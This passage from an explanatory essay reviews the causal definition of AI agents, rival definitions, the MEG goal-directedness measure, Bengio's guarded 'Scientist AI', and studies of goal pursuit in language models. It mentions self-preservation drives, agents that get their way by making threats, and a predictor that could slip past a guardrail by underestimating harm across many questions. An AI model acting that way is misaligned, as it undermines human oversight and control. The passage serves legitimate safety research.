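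Everitt had already partly answered Carey by saying that the paper should have highlighted an appendix in which the division follows from the object-level variables of a repeated game. In each round, an algorithm chooses one of several options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines, and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first, so the payout odds affect the second policy through the first reward. The modeller removes the first round's choice and reward from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the odds to the policy, and then merges the two rounds' odds into one variable and the two policies into another. The procedure correctly labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility.

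On this approach, object-level variables take a new value in each round, and mechanisms are whatever generates those values. That would settle how to draw the 2024 mouse if the cheese moves every round. The cheese's position is then an object-level variable, and a mouse that goes to the cheese it can see is following a single rule throughout, like the thermostat. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, the experimenter has to make a lasting change, such as sliding the cheese to the opposite side whenever the mouse sets off, and see whether the mouse learns a new rule.

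However, the approach needs a repeated situation, and some important decisions happen only once. It can also be unclear what counts as a round. For a language model, a round could be a message, a conversation or a whole training run, and the policy would be different in each case. The same uncertainty made it hard to say whether the technician's message changed the model's policy.

Roman Leventov raised a problem that arises even when the rounds are clear. He read the paper as assuming that mechanisms don't change within a round, which he thought was dangerous to assume about agents that can reflect on their own policies. Humans can change a policy after a single event, and others know it. A diner who gets food poisoning may never return to the restaurant, and the restaurant is more careful because of this. Leventov concluded that other players should allow for arrows from ordinary events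 to policies. The pseudocode for Algorithm 1 returns an error if the graph contains such an arrow.

A modeller could avoid the error by treating the poisoning as the end of a round, or "eat there until something goes wrong" as the diner's policy all along. Both descriptions are legitimate, but the modeller must know in advance which events will make the diner reconsider. The procedure also measures policies after learning has settled, which may never happen for a person who rethinks things after every striking event.

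Kenton and his co-authors themselves identify a related failure, involving an agent that benefits from its policy but not from its individual actions. Suppose a lender sues borrowers who don't repay. The lawsuits bring in no money, but borrowers who know about them repay their loans. A chain of arrows leads from the policy of suing, through the borrowers' policies, to the lender's income, but none leads there from a lawsuit. Algorithm 1 holds the borrowers' policies fixed when it tests whether the lender's policy responds to anything, so suing makes no difference to the lender in that test. As a result, it recognises the borrowers as agents but labels the lender's decision and income as chance variables.

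The theorem excludes such cases by assumption, and Kenton and his coauthors leave open which agents learn to influence their utility in this way. This omission is significant for safety research because threats and promises work like the lender's lawsuits. A test for agents ought to detect a system that gets its way by being known to carry out threats.

### Whether anyone could run the test

Kenton's rough estimate of the running time counts only the pairs of variables to compare. Ten variables form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. For each pair, the published pseudocode also loops over every joint setting of the other eight variables. If each has two values, there are up to 2⁸ = 256 settings per pair, or 23,040 in total. The experimenter can stop as soon as one setting reveals an arrow, but has to try all of them before concluding that there isn't one.

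Ten variables also make a small model, because each object-level variable has its own mechanism, so there are only five of each. A mechanism can have many more than two values. For example, a two-valued variable with three two-valued causes can depend on them in 256 ways even without randomness, and the theorem assumes that the experimenter can impose any of these. If the system learns by training, the experimenter may have to retrain it for each new combination of mechanisms before measuring its policy. Kenton suggested using fewer, coarser variables when this takes too much work. That would save time but could change the labels.

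Carey judged overall that the definition adds some conceptual clarity but mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt didn't think this counted against it. He saw the work's main value as clarifying concepts such as influence, incentives and agency, and wrote that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". Another commenter objected that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data, causal experiments and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He said it matters that an experiment could detect agents in principle, because this grounds people's thinking even if nobody can run the experiment. But he thought an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment was not possible, "at least not yet".

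Everitt added that causal influence diagrams were never meant for inferring graphs automatically. That may be true of the diagrams, but the paper he co-wrote says its algorithms open a path to automatic inference, especially in software simulations where experiments are easy to run. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which he co-wrote in 2024, describes the earlier algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. His defence is reasonable for the actor-critic system, where a thought experiment was enough to show that a diagram was wrong. It is less helpful when nobody understands a large trained system well enough to predict how it would respond.

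The published claims also became narrower. Kenton and colleagues wrote on DeepMind's blog in August 2022 that the definition "gives clear principles" for modelling AI agents and their incentives. In the abstract of that month's paper, they promised an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data and stated no conditions, although they added some in the conclusion. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they promised an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions. The new wording fits Kenton's view that the presence of agency is more robust than the number of agents. It also indicates that someone has to choose the variables, but not that someone has to decide which of them are mechanisms.

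## The definition in the debate over goal-directedness

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed at least half a dozen definitions of an agent, including the one from Kenton and his co-authors. The definitions differ on what makes something an agent. Researchers have since also disputed whether agency comes in degrees and whether an AI system has to be an agent to be dangerous or useful.

### What marks an agent

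Under Dennett's *intentional stance*, it makes sense to treat something as an agent when doing so helps people predict its behaviour. Kenton and his co-authors describe their definition as either an elaboration of this view or an alternative to it, depending on how one reads Dennett. They keep his idea of acting for reasons, but look for the reasons in how the system would adapt rather than in how useful the description is to an observer. They also accept the standard economic picture, in which an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective. Economists usually know in advance who is deciding and what they want, but the causal definition doesn't require this.

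Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised the intentional stance in 2018. If a system is pursuing an objective, someone who knows the objective should be able to describe its behaviour very briefly, so they look for behaviour that can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and his co-authors object that when a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, the record of its choice is already as short as it can be, so no objective can shorten it. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as pursuing an objective when it is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe.

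Longer records would help answer the objection about short descriptions. A hundred trials with the cheese in random places produce a long list of lefts and rights, and "it went to the cheese" summarizes that list in a few words. But a mouse with a fixed reflex for following the smell would leave the same record as a mouse that could learn a new rule.

Alex Flint's 2020 proposal concerns *optimising systems*, parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of end states. Kenton and his co-authors call it insightful but say it leaves open which part of such a system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint adds that some systems can be redirected towards a different end state. Kenton and his co-authors doubt that this would locate the decisions, because changing almost any variable affects the outcome. For example, salting the ice, moving the cheese and retraining the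 mouse would all affect how often the mouse eats.

Richard Ngo's list of traits for goal-directed systems, also from 2020, is much more demanding. The traits are self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Kenton and his co-authors think each leaves room for interpretation, and want a definition that also covers far simpler agents. A mouse could meet their definition while lacking most of Ngo's traits. That makes their definition better for finding agents, but Ngo's list is probably closer to what makes some agents dangerous.

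They agree most closely with Scott Garrabrant, who in 2021 described agents as ways for the future to influence the past. The mouse goes right because of where it will find cheese later, though nothing literally travels backwards in time. The mechanised graph shows this influence as arrows from the mechanisms of later variables to the policy. Garrabrant says the influence runs through the agent's model of the future, whereas the causal definition doesn't mention a model. The difference may be small, because in *Agency from a causal perspective* MacDermott, Fox and colleagues announce a result that an agent needs a causal model to adapt.

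Kenton and his co-authors also make a narrower claim that someone could accept while rejecting their definition. They say that counterfactual adaptation (how a system would change if its actions had different effects) can distinguish what the system is trying to influence from what it influences incidentally. For example, a delivery firm's vans wear down the roads. If the council laid asphalt the vans couldn't damage, the firm would keep its routes, so the wear is incidental. If a bridge closed and parcels began to arrive late, the firm would change its routes, because it is trying to deliver on time.

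Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead examine the system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They assume an observer knows how these internal states change, which they admit is a strong assumption. The observer then tries to interpret each one as a belief about the world. This works only if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires when the system receives new information, and the outputs are optimal for some goal given those beliefs.

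Suppose a mouse starts with no idea where the cheese is, and its nose is right 80% of the time. After one smell of cheese on the right, it should believe with probability 0.8 that the cheese is there. After a second, independent smell, the probability should be

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

This interpretation fails if the mouse's brain is in the same state after one smell as after two, because one state can't stand for both beliefs. The beliefs may be false as long as they are consistent, so a mouse with a blocked nose could still qualify.

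Biehl and Virgo note that, unlike Kenton and his co-authors, they leave out the process that created the system. A robot whose policy stopped changing after training could therefore be an agent on their account. Their method requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes systems that only approximate it. Here too, the trivial goal that values every outcome equally would fit any output.

### Kind or degree

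In December 2024, MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better than chance someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
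2. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG = E[ln π(D | o)] − ln(1/n),

where π(D | o) is the probability that the policy from step 2 gives to the system's actual choice D after it observes o. Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and heads for it 80% of the time. The best policy predicts this with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

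MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to cross from the top left to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They took policies that usually make the best move but sometimes pick one at random. They scored each policy both for the reward it was meant to earn and for whichever goal a neural network found to fit it best:

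| Chance of a random move | Score for the known goal | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as behaviour becomes random, as a measure of goal-directedness should. But in the first row, the network found a goal that scores more than ten times as high as the real one. MEG models an imperfect agent as making fewer mistakes where they matter more, but these policies make mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, which probably lowers the score for the real goal. A high score therefore means that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but not that anyone trained the system to pursue that goal.

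In a second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal became easier, growing from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say it declined overall because many policies do well at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares is harder to achieve by accident.

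MEG measures goal-directedness in degrees and doesn't need mechanism variables, and researchers can compute it, at least for small problems. Its main weakness is that it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in observed conditions. In the rooms where the robot mouse learned to go to yellow tiles, for example, wanting cheese and wanting yellow tiles predict the same moves, so both goals get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's may help distinguish true goals from such lookalikes, but leave this to future work. Combining the two approaches would be valuable because MEG can score a policy that no longer changes, while the causal definition generally doesn't count such a policy as an agent.

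MEG is also worse at separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. The mouse on the ice would therefore score at least as high for its position as for the cheese, whereas Kenton's two questions about each arrow show that it wants the position only to get the cheese.

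Several of Kenton's co-authors came to see adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. They borrow a ranking from Dennett, in which creatures adapt by evolution, experience, planning or, at the highest level, learning from others. They think language models probably belong at the highest level, since people can teach them in a prompt.

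Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also start from Kenton's definition but reach nearly the opposite view of language models. They add a requirement that the system represent how actions relate to outcomes, and they rank adaptation by how deeply it changes the system. They place language models on the lowest level, below a robotic gripper that updates its own policy, because a language model adjusts to the conversation without changing its parameters. A scale of agency therefore doesn't settle the argument about systems with fixed weights, since we still have to decide which kind of adaptation counts for more.

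### Whether danger requires agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to pursue powerful AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) share the worries about unintended goals and self-preservation that motivate Kenton and his co-authors, and add that a system trained to imitate people may pick up the human drive for self-preservation. They propose a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain its data and answers questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, or estimate the harm from another AI's proposed action so that a guardrail could block the action. Matt MacDermott co-wrote both this paper and *Discovering Agents*.

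Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how developers might train the part that makes predictions. The training process never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, and developers don't select later versions by how deployment went. The data also records most text as claims that someone made, so that the predictor treats people's goals as facts to explain and doesn't adopt them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor could get past it only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that. The result depends heavily on the assumption that such predictors are rare to begin with, which Bengio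 and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

By Kenton's definition, this predictor together with its training would probably still be an agent, because training would produce different predictions if developers scored them differently. Like the critic in the actor-critic system, it aims at accuracy. But the critic's advice affects the rewards it has to predict, while the predictor learns from a fixed set of data that its answers can't change. No chain of arrows leads from its predictions through the world to its score, so it has no instrumental control incentive there. What Bengio and colleagues want to exclude is therefore closer to goal-directed influence on the world than to agency in Kenton's sense, and the narrower test of counterfactual adaptation fits their purpose better than his definition does.

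They connect agency with the danger that humans lose control to a system with goals of its own, but they don't claim that all danger requires agency. A predictor that wrongly rated a drug as safe could kill patients without pursuing anything. In their 2026 argument, they set aside honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the misuse of accurate predictions by people.

Even for that danger, a harmless component doesn't guarantee a harmless system. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, telling it what happened and asking again. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. Miehling and colleagues at IBM argue more generally that a system can have abilities its parts lack, so researchers who study models one at a time will underestimate the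 risks. They don't discuss Bengio's proposal, but their argument applies to it. A safety researcher would still have to test the whole loop, even if the Scientist AI had passed every test on its own.

Avoiding agents may also be unnecessary. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that navigation systems pursue a goal to some degree but show no drive to preserve themselves. They suggest that AI with only some of the features of agency could perhaps provide most of the benefits with a fraction of the danger. They also acknowledge strong incentives to build more agentic systems, which could research topics independently or even run companies. Bengio's worry is most convincing for these systems, because an AI that runs a company has far more to gain from money and influence than a navigation system does. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to favour more autonomous systems, and hope that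 a safer way to get the benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on limits.

### What language models aim at, and how strongly

Leading AI companies now sell systems they call agents, so researchers often don't need a test to know that an agent is present. They still need to know what goal the agent is pursuing and how strongly.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal they have been given. Their score is

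(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A model would score 2/3 if it built a 17 cm tower when random choices would build one of 15 cm and full use of its abilities would build one of 18 cm. A weak model can score 1 by fully using its abilities, so the score measures effort separately from skill.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks. The first task was to measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The second was to work out how to divide the blocks into two nearly equal towers, and the third was to build those towers despite random errors and distractions. The fourth was to do the whole job, starting with the measurements. They also tested each model's ability on separate steps, such as judging a block's height from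 noisy measurements. They ran each model 30 times on each task and step for each number of blocks, then simulated 10,000 attempts per task and setting to predict how each model would do if it used its full abilities.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a worse pair of towers without doing so. Longer conversations did not fully explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

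The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But these models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may lack persistence, or it may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short, and that difference matters more for safety than the score does.

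In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the goal inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes, and trained small neural networks to read its internal activity. These networks let them reconstruct a rough map of the maze, with about 70% of the squares correct and the model and the goal in approximately the right places.

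On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using inaccurate information about where things were. Some of this agreement may be chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open maze. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information in the maps. When Arghal and colleagues altered its internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once, in particular places.

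Arghal and colleagues got their most useful result for finding unintended goals from behaviour alone. They put a key in a maze that had no door, so collecting it achieved nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An experiment in Kenton's style could test this by changing what keys do, telling the model about the change, and seeing whether it still goes after them.
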